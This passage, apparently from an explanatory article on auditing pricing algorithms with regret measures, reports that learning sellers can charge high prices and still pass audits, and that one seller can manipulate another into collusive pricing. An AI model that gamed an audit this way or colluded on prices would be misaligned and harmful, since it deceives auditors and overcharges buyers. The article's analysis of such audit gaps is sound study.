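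The first seller earns about 0.171 a round by charging 0.60 when its rival charges 0.66, and could earn 0.177 by charging 0.52 (figures calculated from the model). Its regret is therefore about 0.006 a round, so small that an auditor would need around 20,000 rounds at each price to detect it reliably. If the permitted range includes a cost of 0.26, the seller passes no matter how much data the auditor has, because 0.60 would be the best price for a seller with that cost. Simulated sellers have passed this way without any intention to deceive. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that a common reinforcement learning algorithm settled on high prices, and that its estimated regret was low when the permitted costs extended far beyond its real costs. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

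An audit based on external regret would miss even more. In the 2025 paper's example market, one seller manipulates another that uses a mean-based rule. Both charge more than the competitive price for a substantial share of the rounds, and both profit. Neither has any external regret in the long run, but measuring swap regret would expose the problem.

#### What an audit could show a learner

A learner's developers know its reward, so pretended costs don't affect their audit of the learner. If they can also see the shaper's moves, they can calculate the learner's regret directly. Low regret limits how much the shaper could have gained by manipulation. This limit applies only to the run they examined, and a shaper that has behaved well so far can still change.

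High regret is harder to interpret. The learner may be slow, its environment may have changed, or it may be cooperating with a partner that rewards it for doing so. In the experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the exploited learner and the one that reached mutual cooperation both had a regret of nearly 1 per round, so only comparing their payoffs with the fallback payoff distinguishes them.
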